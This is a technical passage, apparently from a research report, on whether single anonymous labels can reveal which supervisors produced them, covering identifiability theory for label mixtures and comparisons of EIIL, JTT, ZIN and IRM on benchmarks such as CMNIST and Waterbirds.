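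Both explanations give the table above, because 80% and 90% average to 85%, and 80% and 70% average to 75%. Pooling therefore hides the only difference between the explanations. The environment records would make that difference obvious by showing which feature's match rate changes between environments.

Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends this beyond the example. For any pooled distribution of this kind, there is another process that generates the same distribution but has different stable features, including at least one of the original shortcuts. The proof reverses the order of events. Suppose the original process draws a stable feature $X_v$, then the label, then a shortcut $X_s$. The new process draws $X_s$ first, then the label with the probability it has given $X_s$, and finally $X_v$ with the probability it has given both:

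$$P(X_s)\,P(Y \mid X_s)\,P(X_v \mid Y, X_s) = P(X_v, X_s, Y)$$

This equation is the chain rule of probability, which holds for every distribution. The proof matches only the pooled data and does not construct environments for the new process, but such environments are usually easy to add because any probability strictly between 0 and 1 is the average of a higher one and a lower one.

How strongly a feature predicts the label does not always reveal whether it is a shortcut. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using graphs, such as molecules, in which one part determines the label and another is a shortcut. The first part matches the label 80% of the time, while the shortcut matches it 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. In the pooled data both match 80% of the time, so the data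 would look the same if their roles were exchanged.

### Colored digits with the roles reversed

The colored digits from the IRM experiments, often called CMNIST, follow the first explanation. $X_1$ is the digit's shape, $X_2$ is its color, and color is the shortcut. Lin and colleagues built a second dataset, MCOLOR, that follows the second explanation, so the label depends on color and shape is the shortcut. In both test sets, the shortcut matches the label only 10% of the time. The test accuracies were:

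| Method | Uses true environments | CMNIST | MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL did slightly better than IRM on CMNIST and far worse on MCOLOR. Its training accuracy was 72.5% on CMNIST and 74.0% on MCOLOR, close to the 75% that shape alone would give, so it seems to have learned shape both times. The theory predicts this, because the two training sets have the same distribution and a method that uses only images and labels should learn roughly the same model from both. A model that follows shape should score about 75% on the CMNIST test and 10% on the MCOLOR test, while one that follows color should score about 10% and 85%.

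Results on CMNIST alone would suggest that EIIL removes the need for environment records, but on MCOLOR ordinary training did better than EIIL. IRM was the only method in the comparison that did well on both, and it had environment records that the others lacked.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that if a shortcut behaves the same way in every environment, the right features can remain undetermined even with unlimited data and complete records of which environment each example came from. Similarly, knowing who gave each label wouldn't expose a habit that all the supervisors share. Zhou and colleagues also constructed cases in which the records do determine the answer but, under a hardness assumption, no efficient algorithm can find it.

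### What EIIL and JTT assume instead

Since the data can't distinguish between the two explanations, a method that picks one must rely on something other than the data. According to Lin and colleagues, EIIL, JTT and Learning from Failure rely on the assumption that the first model depends heavily or entirely on the shortcut. JTT also relies on group labels, which Liu and colleagues used to tune it.

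Another experiment by Lin and colleagues shows how much results depend on this assumption. They generated data in which a shortcut's reliability changes over time, and tested each model under four conditions. In one version, the stable feature was the better predictor. It matched the label 90% of the time, while the shortcut matched it 99.9% of the time in the first half of the data and 70% in the second, or about 85% overall. EIIL's worst test accuracy was 16.8%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training (ERM). In another version, the shortcut was the better predictor, matching the label about 95% of the time compared with 80% for the stable feature. In that version, EIIL's worst accuracy was 59.4% and ERM's was 7.6%.

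Another problem with EIIL is that it assigns each example to a group separately. Lin and colleagues proved that this allows partitions, such as the split by label, that make even the right feature look unreliable. Their own method avoids this by basing the partition on additional information, such as when each example was collected.

Chen and colleagues instead assume that the stable part and the shortcut never predict the label equally well in any environment. They argue that this resolves Lin and colleagues' example, but as written it doesn't, because both explanations of that example satisfy the assumption. In each explanation, $X_2$ matches the label more often than $X_1$ in every environment.

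Their method, GALA, also divides the data by a first model's errors. When the stable part of the graph matched the label 80% of the time and the shortcut 90%, GALA reached 76.4% accuracy and EIIL 51.5%. GALA also did well when the stable part was the better predictor. But no two of the four datasets in this comparison differed only in which part was stable and which was the shortcut, as CMNIST and MCOLOR do.

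### One supervisor or two

Lin and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to supervisors exactly as stated. They treat the direct causes of the label as the features worth learning, but when supervisor B labels an answer, the answer's length is a direct cause of the label. Pooling still hides differences between supervisors in the same way, as the two-supervisor example shows without the theorem.

In the version where B gives 40% of the labels, 94% of the labels are true where length and correctness agree, and 54% are true where they disagree.

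Now suppose that a single supervisor, C, gave every label. C tries to judge correctness but finds it hard when length and correctness clash, perhaps because a long wrong answer looks thorough and a short correct one looks incomplete. C correctly labels 94% of the answers where length and correctness agree and 54% of those where they clash. For every kind of answer, C gives each label exactly as often as A and B do together. In the original example, a separate coin toss decides who labels each answer, so no pattern across answers could reveal the second supervisor, and the two datasets have the same distribution.

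Other explanations fit too:

| Who gave the labels | True labels where length and correctness agree | True labels where they clash |
|---|---|---|
| A (60%), right 90% of the time, and B (40%), who follows length | 94% | 54% |
| C alone, who finds clashing answers hard | 94% | 54% |
| Two supervisors with equal shares: one right 94% of the time on both kinds, the other 94% and 14% | 94% | 54% |
| A perfect judge (48%), a supervisor who follows length (40%) and one who guesses (12%) | 94% | 54% |

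So these labels don't determine the number of supervisors, their shares or their habits. The same is true whenever each input has one unattributed label, because we can learn at most the blend $P(y \mid x)$ from the data, and a single supervisor who follows that blend would fit them just as well. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) describes errors that depend only on the input as the special case of labeler-dependent errors in which there is one labeler. Without records of who gave each label, we can also rewrite any mixture of labelers as a single labeler whose errors depend on the input.

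JTT gives the same error set under every explanation in the table. If A and B gave the labels, 77% of this set came from B, and JTT seems to have been fairly successful at finding a supervisor. If C gave them, the same set is one person's mistakes, mostly on hard answers. For a developer comparing these two explanations, seeing the data should not change confidence in either one, however large the dataset.

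The two cases call for different fixes. If B exists, replacing B with another supervisor like A would raise the share of true labels on clashing answers from 54% to 90%. If C gave all the labels, there is no B to replace, so the developer would need to help C judge the clashing answers or find someone who can judge them better.

Knowing some correct answers would only partly help. When B gives half the labels, only 45% of the labels on clashing answers are correct. This is below the 50% expected from guessing, so difficulty alone can't explain it, and C must also lean slightly toward long answers. The figure would be evidence of a preference for long answers, but that preference could still belong to one supervisor or to several.

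### Skill and difficulty

Researchers who combine labels from many people have long dealt with a related problem. A wrong label may come from a careless labeler or from a hard example. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced a model called GLAD, which includes both. Each labeler $i$ has a skill $\alpha_i$, and each image $j$ has an easiness $\beta_j$, which is always positive. The probability of a correct label depends on their product:

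$$P(\text{label is correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i \beta_j}}$$

A labeler with no skill is right half the time, and so is everyone on an extremely hard image. A labeler with negative skill is wrong more than half the time, perhaps because they misunderstood the instructions.

Skill and easiness are hard to tell apart because only their product affects the chance of a correct label. A labeler with skill 2 has an 88% chance of correctly labeling an image with easiness 1, and so does a labeler with skill 1 on an image with easiness 2. Whitehill and colleagues separate the two by using labels from identified people who worked on the same images. The images can't explain why one person does worse than others on the same set, though an image that everyone struggles with is probably hard. GLAD uses EM to estimate skill, easiness and the true labels together.

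GLAD worked well in tests. In a simulation, 50 labelers each judged 1,000 images, half of them hard. GLAD got 4.5% of the true labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for an earlier model that included skill but not difficulty, and 11.2% for majority vote. On 160 photographs of real and posed smiles, GLAD agreed with experts 78% of the time, compared with 72% for majority vote. But the photographs had 3,572 labels in total, or about 22 each. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) notes that models of this family also measure difficulty better than simple agreement statistics do, though measuring agreement requires more than one label per example.

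With one anonymous label per image, this comparison is impossible. If labeler $i$ gives a share $\pi_i$ of the labels, the chance that image $j$ has a correct label is

$$c_j = \sum_i \pi_i\, \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i \beta_j}}$$

If $c_j$ is above 50%, a single labeler with skill 1 gives the same chance when the image's easiness is $\ln\big(c_j / (1 - c_j)\big)$. In the running example, supervisor C would have skill 1, and the easiness would be 2.75 where length and correctness agree and 0.16 where they disagree. GLAD can therefore fit the data from A and B using differences in difficulty alone.

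The developer does not even know $c_j$, because calculating it requires the correct answers. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) illustrates this with an input whose labels fall into three classes with probabilities of 25%, 45% and 30%. One table of error rates reproduces these figures if the second class is correct with probability 59%, and another does so if that probability is 70%.

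Even with complete records, GLAD would still be unsuitable for finding B. B is always right on one half of the answers and always wrong on the other, so B's skill would have to be both infinitely high and infinitely low. GLAD would presumably estimate B's skill as near zero, the value for someone who guesses.

### Could real data and networks break the tie?

These results allow for any process that could have produced the data, however unlikely. A defender of EIIL or JTT could reply that real tasks are more regular. MCOLOR does look contrived, since people sort digits by shape much more often than by color. And if networks usually learn shortcuts before the task, a first model's errors could be informative in practice.

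Some assumption of this kind is necessary. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) studied labels whose chance of being wrong varies with the input. It found that learning from such labels alone is impossible without strong assumptions, and that ordinary ERM already achieves the best error guarantee available. Any reliable advantage of JTT over ERM must therefore come from a regularity in the data or the network.

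Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, state precisely when one such regularity holds. Let $m$ be the share of training examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label, and let $k$ measure how strong a feature is. In a simplified mathematical model of a very wide network, the shortcut dominates early training if

$$k_{\text{shortcut}}\,(2m - 1) > k_{\text{task}}$$

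The expected loss is then initially below $\log 2$, the loss of a coin toss, for every example where the shortcut agrees with the label, and above it for every example where they conflict. JTT depends on this separation. In Waterbirds, the background agrees with the label in 95% of the training images, so it only has to be about 1.1 times as strong a feature as the bird. In the running example, the stored labels match length 75% of the time when B gives half of them and 70% when B gives 40%, so length would have to be 2 or 2.5 times as strong as correctness, respectively. These figures are rough because the condition doesn't account for wrong labels.

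Fazla and Hashemi also saw the effect in a real network, which learned the backgrounds of Waterbirds images much faster than the birds. However, they treat the two strengths as unknown, and calculating $m$ requires knowing which feature is the shortcut. A developer with unattributed labels therefore can't check whether the condition holds.

The same regularity makes difficulty harder to measure. If the shortcut dominates training, it also dominates any score based on the loss. Fazla and Hashemi point out that a common-looking bird can get a higher difficulty score than an unusual one only because of its background. A high loss would then be a good sign that an example conflicts with the shortcut but a poor sign that it is hard.

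To support training a better student, the reply needs evidence that networks learn supervisors' actual habits before they learn the task. This is plausible for habits based on length, which is easy to detect. It is less plausible when a grader has misread a complicated instruction, because that mistake may be as hard to learn as the task.

Claims about who gave the labels need evidence about supervisors. Regularities in how networks learn cannot distinguish A and B from C, because a network would receive the same distribution of training data in both cases. For example, a single grader's accuracy might rarely fall from 94% to 54% when length and correctness conflict, while the accuracy of a pool containing a grader who follows length might often do so. A researcher could test this on data with known labelers by hiding the names, inferring the groups and comparing them with both the true supervisors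 and the difficulty of the examples. The test should include some datasets labeled by one person. If a method finds equally distinct groups in those datasets, such groups are not evidence of a second supervisor.

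## Theory: what extra assumptions or records would make supervisors recoverable

A developer needs more than single unattributed labels to tell whether they came from supervisors A and B or from supervisor C alone. The developer could assume that supervisors label in a particular way, record which labels came from the same supervisor, or use a side record related to who was working, such as the time of each label.

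### Mixtures of coins

The problem is easiest to see without any inputs. Suppose someone has two possibly biased coins, picks one at random before every flip, and records only heads or tails. Kaptein and Ketelaar (2018) point out in *Maximum likelihood estimation of a finite mixture of logistic regression models* that each coin's chance of heads can't be recovered from these flips. If half of the flips are heads, both coins could be fair, or they could be used equally often and have a 20% and an 80% chance of heads. Any other pair fits equally well if its average chance of heads, weighted by how often each coin is used, is also 50%.

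Now suppose the person flips the chosen coin $N$ times before putting it back, and writes down the number of heads in each batch. That number has $N+1$ possible values, and their frequencies must sum to 1, so the data supply $N$ separate figures. A mixture of $G$ coins has $2G-1$ unknowns, namely $G$ chances of heads and $G-1$ shares (the last share is whatever remains). The data can determine the coins only if there are at least as many figures as unknowns:

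$$2G - 1 \le N, \quad \text{or} \quad G \le \frac{N+1}{2}$$

Henry Teicher proved in 1961 that this is also sufficient, as Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter explain in *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018). Two coins therefore need batches of three flips, and three coins need batches of five. Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter also simulated two coins with chances of heads of 27% and 82%, using 500 flips in each dataset to show the effect of grouping. Their estimates clustered around the true values with 100 batches of five flips, but spread out along a curve of equally good answers with 250 batches of two.

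For each of the four kinds of answer in the running example, supervisors A and B are like two coins mixed in unknown proportions, and each stored label is a batch of one flip. Without batches of several flips from the same coin, a developer needs an assumption that connects how a supervisor treats one kind of answer with how they treat another.

### Assuming that supervisors are logistic

The usual assumption is logistic regression. Each supervisor $k$ adds up the features of the input using personal weights $\beta_k$, and the sum sets the chance of label 1:

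$$P(y = 1 \mid x) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \sigma(\beta_k^\top x), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is supervisor $k$'s share of the labels. When inputs vary enough, such a blend has a shape that no single logistic supervisor can produce. For example, let $x$ be the difference in length between two answers, and suppose two supervisors with equal shares weight it differently, one by 4 and the other by 0.5. Together they choose the longer answer 80% of the time at $x = 1$ and 91% of the time at $x = 3$. A single logistic supervisor who chose it 80% of the time at $x = 1$ would choose it 99% of the time at $x = 3$.

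Follmann and Lambert (1991), in *Identifiability of finite mixtures of logistic regression models*, gave an early condition for how much variety is enough. As Kaptein and Ketelaar state it, if one feature takes $q$ distinct values, the labels can determine $k$ supervisors whenever

$$k \le \sqrt{q + 2} - 1$$

Seven distinct values are enough for two supervisors, 14 for three and 100 for nine. However, Follmann and Lambert let only the intercept, a constant added to each supervisor's sum, vary between supervisors. Their supervisors therefore differ in how lenient they are but respond to every feature in the same way. A and B respond to different features, so the result doesn't cover them.

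When the weights differ as well, too little variety in the inputs can make it impossible to match up a supervisor's behavior on different inputs. Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter give an example with numerical outcomes, restated here as scores for answers. Two supervisors each give half the scores. Short answers get scores around 2 and 1, and long answers get scores around 4 and −1. The supervisor who gives short answers a 2 might give long answers either a 4 or a −1, so as answers get longer, the two supervisors' scores could change by +2 and −2 or by −3 and +3. Scores at a third length would show which pairing is right, if each supervisor's scores lie on a straight line.

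The running example provides even less information. Its labels supply four figures, one for each kind of answer, but a model with two logistic supervisors has seven unknowns: an intercept and two weights for each supervisor, plus the share of labels that one of them gave.

*Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions* (Li, Zhang and Bing, 2026) proves a much more general result. Every weight can differ between supervisors, and there can be more supervisors than features. The blend determines the number of supervisors, their shares and their weights if there are finitely many supervisors, their weights lie within a known bound, and the inputs vary continuously in every direction around zero. The result also requires that no supervisor has weights that are all zero and that no two supervisors have opposite weights ($\beta_a = -\beta_b$).

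Reflected pairs cause trouble because $\sigma(t) + \sigma(-t) = 1$. If one supervisor favors long answers and another favors short ones just as strongly, and each gives half of the labels, the combined probability of either label is 50% for every input. A single supervisor who flips a fair coin would produce the same data. If their shares are 60% and 40%, the data look as though the first supervisor gave 20% of the labels and a coin-flipper gave the rest. Exact reflections are presumably rare, but Li and colleagues note that their error bounds may get worse as a pair gets closer to an exact reflection.

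The requirement on the inputs is harder to meet. In preference data, $x$ is usually the difference between the features of two answers, so the dataset would need pairs that differ slightly in every direction. Yes-or-no features, such as whether an answer contains code, violate this requirement, and so does an intercept, because it never varies.

Many supervisors are not logistic. A rule that rejects every answer with a banned word switches abruptly from one label to the other, which would take infinite weights in the logistic formula. People can depart from the formula too. Suppose a grader follows it on 80% of answers and guesses on the rest because of lapses in attention. The chance of label 1 is then $0.8\,\sigma(\beta^\top x) + 0.1$. An analysis that assumes logistic supervisors could mistake this one grader for two supervisors, a careful one who gave 80% of the labels and another who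 always guesses. It could equally mistake the grader for three, the careful one and a reflected pair who gave 10% each.

*Least squares moment identification of binary regression mixtures models* (Auder, Gassiat and Loum, 2018) drops the assumption that the curve $\sigma$ is known and requires only that it be smooth and rise from 0 to 1. If the inputs cover the whole space and no two supervisors' weights point in the same or opposite directions, the labels determine the number of supervisors and the direction of each one's weights, which gives the relative importance of the features. If the directions are also linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as supervisors, the labels also determine the curve, the shares and the full weights.

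But all the supervisors must share one curve, and each must judge by a single weighted sum. A grader who checks short answers carefully and skims long ones doesn't meet these conditions. The theorems also assume that each supervisor's share of the labels is the same for every input, which is false if a company sends its hardest questions to experts. Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter knew of no systematic study of identifiability when the same inputs affect both the shares and the labels.

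All of these results assume unlimited data, and estimates from finite data can be poor even when the theory's conditions hold. In simulations by Auder and colleagues with three groups, ten features and 5,000 labels, a standard maximum-likelihood program failed in about a third of runs.

### Linking labels from the same supervisor

Linked labels make most of these assumptions about form unnecessary. Two labels are linked if the data show that they came from the same supervisor, even if nobody knows which one. Recording a random code for each annotator is enough to link their labels.

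Return to the running example with B giving 40% of the labels, and take two linked labels on different clashing answers, where length and correctness imply opposite labels. If A and B gave the labels, the unknown supervisor is A with probability 0.6, and A is right 90% of the time. B is always wrong on these answers. The probability that both labels are true is

$$0.6 \times 0.9^2 + 0.4 \times 0^2 = 0.486$$

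If C gave all the labels and makes independent errors, the probability is $0.54^2 = 0.292$. The gap of 0.194 is the variance of the supervisors' accuracy on clashing answers. This variance is zero when there is only one supervisor.

Linked labels separate all four of the explanations that fitted the single labels equally well:

| Who gave the labels | One label true | Two linked labels both true | Three linked labels all true |
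|---|---|---|---|
| A (60%) and B (40%) | 54% | 48.6% | 43.7% |
| C alone | 54% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| Two supervisors with equal shares, right 94% and 14% of the time | 54% | 45.2% | 41.7% |
| A perfect judge (48%), a supervisor who follows length (40%) and one who guesses (12%) | 54% | 51.0% | 49.5% |

These figures apply only to clashing answers. About 100 linked pairs would usually be enough to distinguish A and B from C. Distinguishing the first row from the third is harder. If we compared only the share of pairs with two true labels, we would need about 850 pairs for the gap to reach two standard errors.

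The comparison can work without an answer key, because anyone can see whether a label contradicts an answer's length. Over all 1,000 answers, 30% of the labels contradict length under both explanations. Two linked labels on randomly chosen answers both contradict length 15% of the time if A and B were the supervisors, and 9% of the time if C was.

The gain comes entirely from the link. If each label comes from a newly drawn supervisor, two labels on clashing answers are both true with probability $0.54^2 = 0.292$, whether there are two supervisors or one. A developer who pays for five labels per answer but keeps no link between them learns nothing more about who the supervisors are.

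Repeated labels on the same answer provide information about the answers. Suppose C always judges half of the clashing answers correctly and is right only 8% of the time on the other half. C's average is still 54%, but two of C's labels on the same answer would both be correct 50% of the time. To measure differences between supervisors, the linked labels should therefore be on different answers.

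Pairs of linked labels can show that supervisors differ, but not exactly how. A perfect judge who gives 48% of the labels and a second supervisor who is right 12% of the time on clashing answers would match the first row of the table for one label and for two. For three linked labels, the figure is 48.0% for these two supervisors and 43.7% for A and B. Teicher's condition likewise requires three flips per batch for two coins.

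Auder and colleagues extended the result to supervisors who respond to features. With at least three linked responses from each individual, the data determine the number of groups, their shares, their weights and the shape of the curve. The directions of the weights no longer have to be linearly independent, so there can be more groups than features. The inputs must still vary widely, and the theorem still excludes opposite directions, although linked responses can reveal some of those too. For example, if one supervisor picks the longer answer 90% of the time and an equally active one picks the shorter answer 90% of the time, two linked labels both favor the longer answer 41% of the time, compared with 25% for a supervisor who flips a coin.

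Links also help when the labels record preferences and there is no correct answer. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, studied annotators of several types, where each type assigns its own scores, or rewards, to the possible answers. They proved that anonymous comparisons can't determine which answer has the highest average reward. For example, suppose 60% of annotators rate the first answer 2 points higher than the second, and the other 40% rate it 6 points lower. The second answer then has the higher average reward. But under the usual logistic model, annotators choose the first answer 53% of the time, the same rate as a uniform population that slightly prefers it.

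Shirali and colleagues also proved that standard estimators can't recover the variance in rewards between annotator types from anonymous data, but that it can be estimated from pairs of comparisons labeled by the same person. Their method trains a model to predict two choices by one annotator jointly, then subtracts the value independent choices would give, much as 0.292 was subtracted from 0.486 above. They used the estimate to correct direct preference optimization. In a small simulation with three types, the uncorrected method favored a compromise between the types, while the corrected one favored the responses with the highest average reward.

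Even so, a link shows only that labels vary together, which can happen for reasons other than who gave them. If C is careful on some days and careless on others, labels from the same day will agree more than they would if C's errors were independent. The same happens if each batch contains questions of similar difficulty. Assigning questions at random deals with the second problem, but telling C's good days apart from a second person's work requires links that span several days.

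If the links are reliable, they also help assign individual labels to supervisors. A single label that matches an answer's length could easily have come from either A or B. But if ten linked labels on randomly chosen answers all match length, they almost certainly came from B, because A would produce such a run only about one time in a thousand.

### Timestamps, batches and interfaces

Many datasets have no links but do store when each label was entered, which batch it belonged to, or which interface the annotator used. Lin and colleagues' own method, also called ZIN, uses a side record $Z$ of this kind. It learns a function $\rho$ that reads $Z$ and divides each example among $K$ environments. At the same time it trains a representation $\Phi$, a shared classifier $w$, and a separate classifier $w_k$ for each environment:

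$$\min_{\Phi, w} \; \max_{\rho, w_1, \dots, w_K} \; R(w, \Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[ R_k(w, \Phi) - R_k(w_k, \Phi) \big]$$

$R$ is the average loss on all the data, and $R_k$ is the part of it from environment $k$, with each example weighted by the degree to which $\rho$ assigns it to $k$. The bracket measures how much the loss in an environment would fall if that environment had its own classifier. If the features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, the loss doesn't fall. The maximization searches for the division in which the current features are least stable, and the minimization searches for features that remain stable even under that division. Because $\rho$ takes only $Z$ as input, it can't sort the examples by label or by error, as EIIL can.

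Lin and colleagues proved that success depends on two conditions. Let $H(y \mid \cdot)$ be the lowest average loss that any classifier can reach from the given information. For the stable features $X_v$, no division based on $Z$ may improve the prediction:

$$H(y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every } \rho$$

And for each shortcut $X_s$, at least one division must improve it by some fixed amount $C > 0$:

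$$H(y \mid X_s) - H(y \mid X_s, \rho(Z)) \ge C \quad \text{for some } \rho$$

With these conditions, some technical assumptions and a suitable $\lambda$, the method selects exactly the stable features. Both conditions are necessary, because the method leaves out a stable feature if the first fails and keeps a shortcut if the second fails. The proofs cover choosing among given features and learning linear combinations of them, but not the features that a deep network learns.

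In experiments, ZIN did better than EIIL and ERM on all four of these tasks:

| Task and measure | Side record | ERM | EIIL | ZIN | IRM with given environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data, worst accuracy | Time | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| Smiling in celebrity photos, worst accuracy | Seven facial attributes | 47.6% | 50.5% | 67.3% | 75.0% |
| House prices, worst squared error (lower is better) | Year built | 0.67 | 1.39 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
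| Land cover in Africa, accuracy | Location | 58.3% | 64.8% | 66.1% | Not tested |

The results depended strongly on the choice of side record. In the photographs, gender was the shortcut, and ZIN had to detect it from attributes such as eyeglasses and apparent age. With one attribute, its worst accuracy was 47.6%, no better than ERM, and with four it was 63.5%. For land cover, replacing location with climate lowered accuracy to 62.5%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a failure of the first condition, because climate helps predict what grows in a place even when the stable features are known.

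The first condition is a serious obstacle to recovering supervisors. Suppose A and B each give half of the labels overall, but B gives 30% of the morning labels and 70% of the evening labels. Labels match length 65% of the time in the morning and 85% in the evening, so comparing the two periods exposes length as a shortcut. But labels also match the truth 78% of the time in the morning and 62% in the evening, because B is less accurate than A, so the same comparison makes the truth look unstable too.

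In this example, no value of $\lambda$ makes ZIN choose correctness alone. When $\lambda$ is below about 7, using both features minimizes the objective, and the student still follows length when length and correctness conflict. Above that, using neither feature minimizes it. Lin and colleagues advise against using a side record that affects the label other than through the stable features, and here the time of day affects the label through whoever is on shift.

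ZIN can succeed if the supervisors are equally accurate and differ only in their habits. Suppose two graders are each right 80% of the time, but one's mistakes always favor long answers and the other's always favor short ones. The grader who favors long answers gives 60% of the morning labels and 90% of the evening labels. Labels match the truth 80% of the time in both periods, but they favor the longer answer 54% of the time in the morning and 66% in the evening. With any $\lambda$ above about 2.2, ZIN would select correctness alone.

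A timestamp or batch number is therefore useful only if it tracks changes in who is labeling while the overall accuracy of the labels stays constant. It fails if every batch has the same mix of supervisors, and it can fail if later batches contain harder questions. An interface carries a different risk, because it may change the labels directly if it always shows one answer first.

Mixed batches also leave the supervisors' individual habits uncertain. With A and B, the morning labels are right on 93% of answers where length and correctness agree and 63% of those where they clash. The evening figures are 97% and 27%. Two other supervisors would produce the same four figures. One is right on 91% of agreeing answers and 80% of clashing ones. The other is right on 99% and 10%, and gives 24% of the labels in the morning and 76% in the evening.

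*From Task Mixtures to Specialized Experts* (Salehi, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for models trained on mixed data. Each participant's data combine several tasks in unknown proportions, and the participants share only their trained models. If every participant has some data from every task, these models do not determine the specialist model for each task. The paper's guarantee of recovery requires, for each task, a participant whose data come almost entirely from that task. For labels, the equivalent would be a batch for each supervisor in which that supervisor gave almost all the labels.

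Batches like that would also supply links, and using the record this way may be better than using it for ZIN. Even an imperfect link has some value. If two labels in a batch come from the same supervisor half the time and from independently drawn supervisors otherwise, both are true on clashing answers with probability 0.389, well above C's 0.292.

### Which group to trust

Even if one of these routes gives the developer two groups that match the supervisors exactly, the data don't determine which group to call A and which to call B, because swapping the names changes nothing observable. Salehi and colleagues proved that, without labeled examples of each task, even a perfectly recovered set of specialist models can't be matched to its tasks. In the worst case, the expected error is at least half the distance between the two most different specialists, however much data there is. They solve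 the problem with a small set of examples whose tasks are known.

A few labels known to come from B would show which group is B's, but the developer would still have to find out which group is more truthful. A group's size is a poor guide, since B might give 40% of the labels or 60%. Consistency is a worse guide, because B applies the length rule without exception while A makes random slips, so a developer who trusted the more consistent group would choose B. The developer would also need to know the task to judge that a grader who looks only at length is wrong. If the task were to check whether answers met a minimum length, B would be the better supervisor.

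Some trusted labels are therefore necessary. They help only on answers where the two groups tend to give different labels, which in the running example are the clashing ones. If the developer is confident that one group nearly always gives the correct label, one trusted label on a clashing answer is enough to choose between A and B. The developer would need many more if the supervisors seldom disagreed or were about equally accurate.

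## Experiments with known groups hidden from the method

Researchers usually test EIIL and JTT on datasets whose groups they already know. They withhold the group labels during training, then use them to measure worst-group accuracy and to examine the inferred partition. The groups are kinds of examples, such as waterbirds on land, so these tests give only indirect evidence about how well the methods would identify supervisors.

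Four datasets have been standard since 2021, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still uses all of them:

- **CMNIST** contains the colored digits. The model has to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), and a quarter of the labels are wrong. Color matches the label 85% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test.
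- **Waterbirds** contains birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and the background is the shortcut.
- **CelebA** contains photographs of celebrities. The task is to recognize blond hair, and gender is the shortcut. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men.
- **CivilComments** contains online comments to classify as toxic or not. The shortcut is any mention of an identity, such as a religion. Researchers measure accuracy separately on toxic and non-toxic comments for each of eight identities.

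### EIIL's results

On CMNIST, Creager and colleagues found that ordinary training (ERM) reached a test accuracy of 13.8%, IRM with the supplied environments reached 65.5%, and EIIL without them reached 68.4%. A model that used only the digit's shape could reach at most 75%, because some labels were wrong. EIIL's lead over IRM was about as large as the variation between runs, so the more important result is that EIIL matched IRM without the environment labels.

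On Waterbirds, training group DRO on EIIL's environments raised worst-group accuracy to 78.7%, from 60.3% with ERM, and lowered average accuracy by less than half a point. Group DRO with the true groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6%. EIIL put most of the waterbirds on land and most of the landbirds on water in the same environment, so it roughly separated the images whose background conflicted with the bird but merged two of the four predefined groups.

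EIIL also improved worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, from 61.6% to 67.0%, without training labels showing which identities a comment mentioned. Group DRO, which used group labels, reached 69.8%. The environments EIIL inferred here separated the reference model's errors from its correct predictions.

The CMNIST result depends on the wrong labels, because the reference model learns color only when enough of them make shape the weaker predictor. Color matches the given label 85% of the time, so the switch should come when more than 15% of the labels are wrong. When Creager and colleagues varied the number, the results followed this pattern:

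| Wrong labels | Result |
|---|---|
| More than 20% | EIIL matched or beat IRM with the supplied environments |
| 10% to 20% | EIIL did worse than IRM but better than ERM |
| Less than 10% | ERM did well and EIIL failed |

A reference model that has learned shape makes most of its errors on examples with wrong labels, so EIIL separated wrong labels from right ones and trained the student not to rely on shape. Correcting the labels in this dataset would have made EIIL perform worse. When Creager and colleagues replaced the reference model with a rule that used only color, EIIL did well at every noise level. The method for dividing the data was the same throughout, so the failures came from the reference model.

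### What JTT's error set contained

Liu and colleagues examined their partitions in more detail. They tested JTT on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or is neutral. The shortcut there is a negation word such as "never," which is common in contradictions.

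For each dataset, they identified the group on which ERM did worst and checked how much of it was in JTT's error set. Each of these groups makes up about 1% of the training data. The last three columns give worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset | ERM's worst group | Recall | Precision | ERM | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 87.5% | 19.1% | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
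| CelebA | Blond men | 94.7% | 9.4% | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | Neutral pairs with negation | 67.1% | 2.2% | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments mentioning Christians | 96.9% | 7.8% | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, using error sets that contained most of the worst group but consisted mainly of other examples. The MultiNLI figures imply that the error set contained about 30% of the training data. Given the size of the worst group, not much more than 3% of the error set could have belonged to it.

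The other examples in the error set were not a random sample. The table below combines the enrichment figures for Waterbirds with the group sizes listed in *SAGE* (2026) to estimate the makeup of the error set, which had about 257 images:

| Group | Training images | Enrichment | Approximate share of error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 15.92 | 19% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.97 | 27% |
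| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 2.40 | 53% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.02 | 1% |

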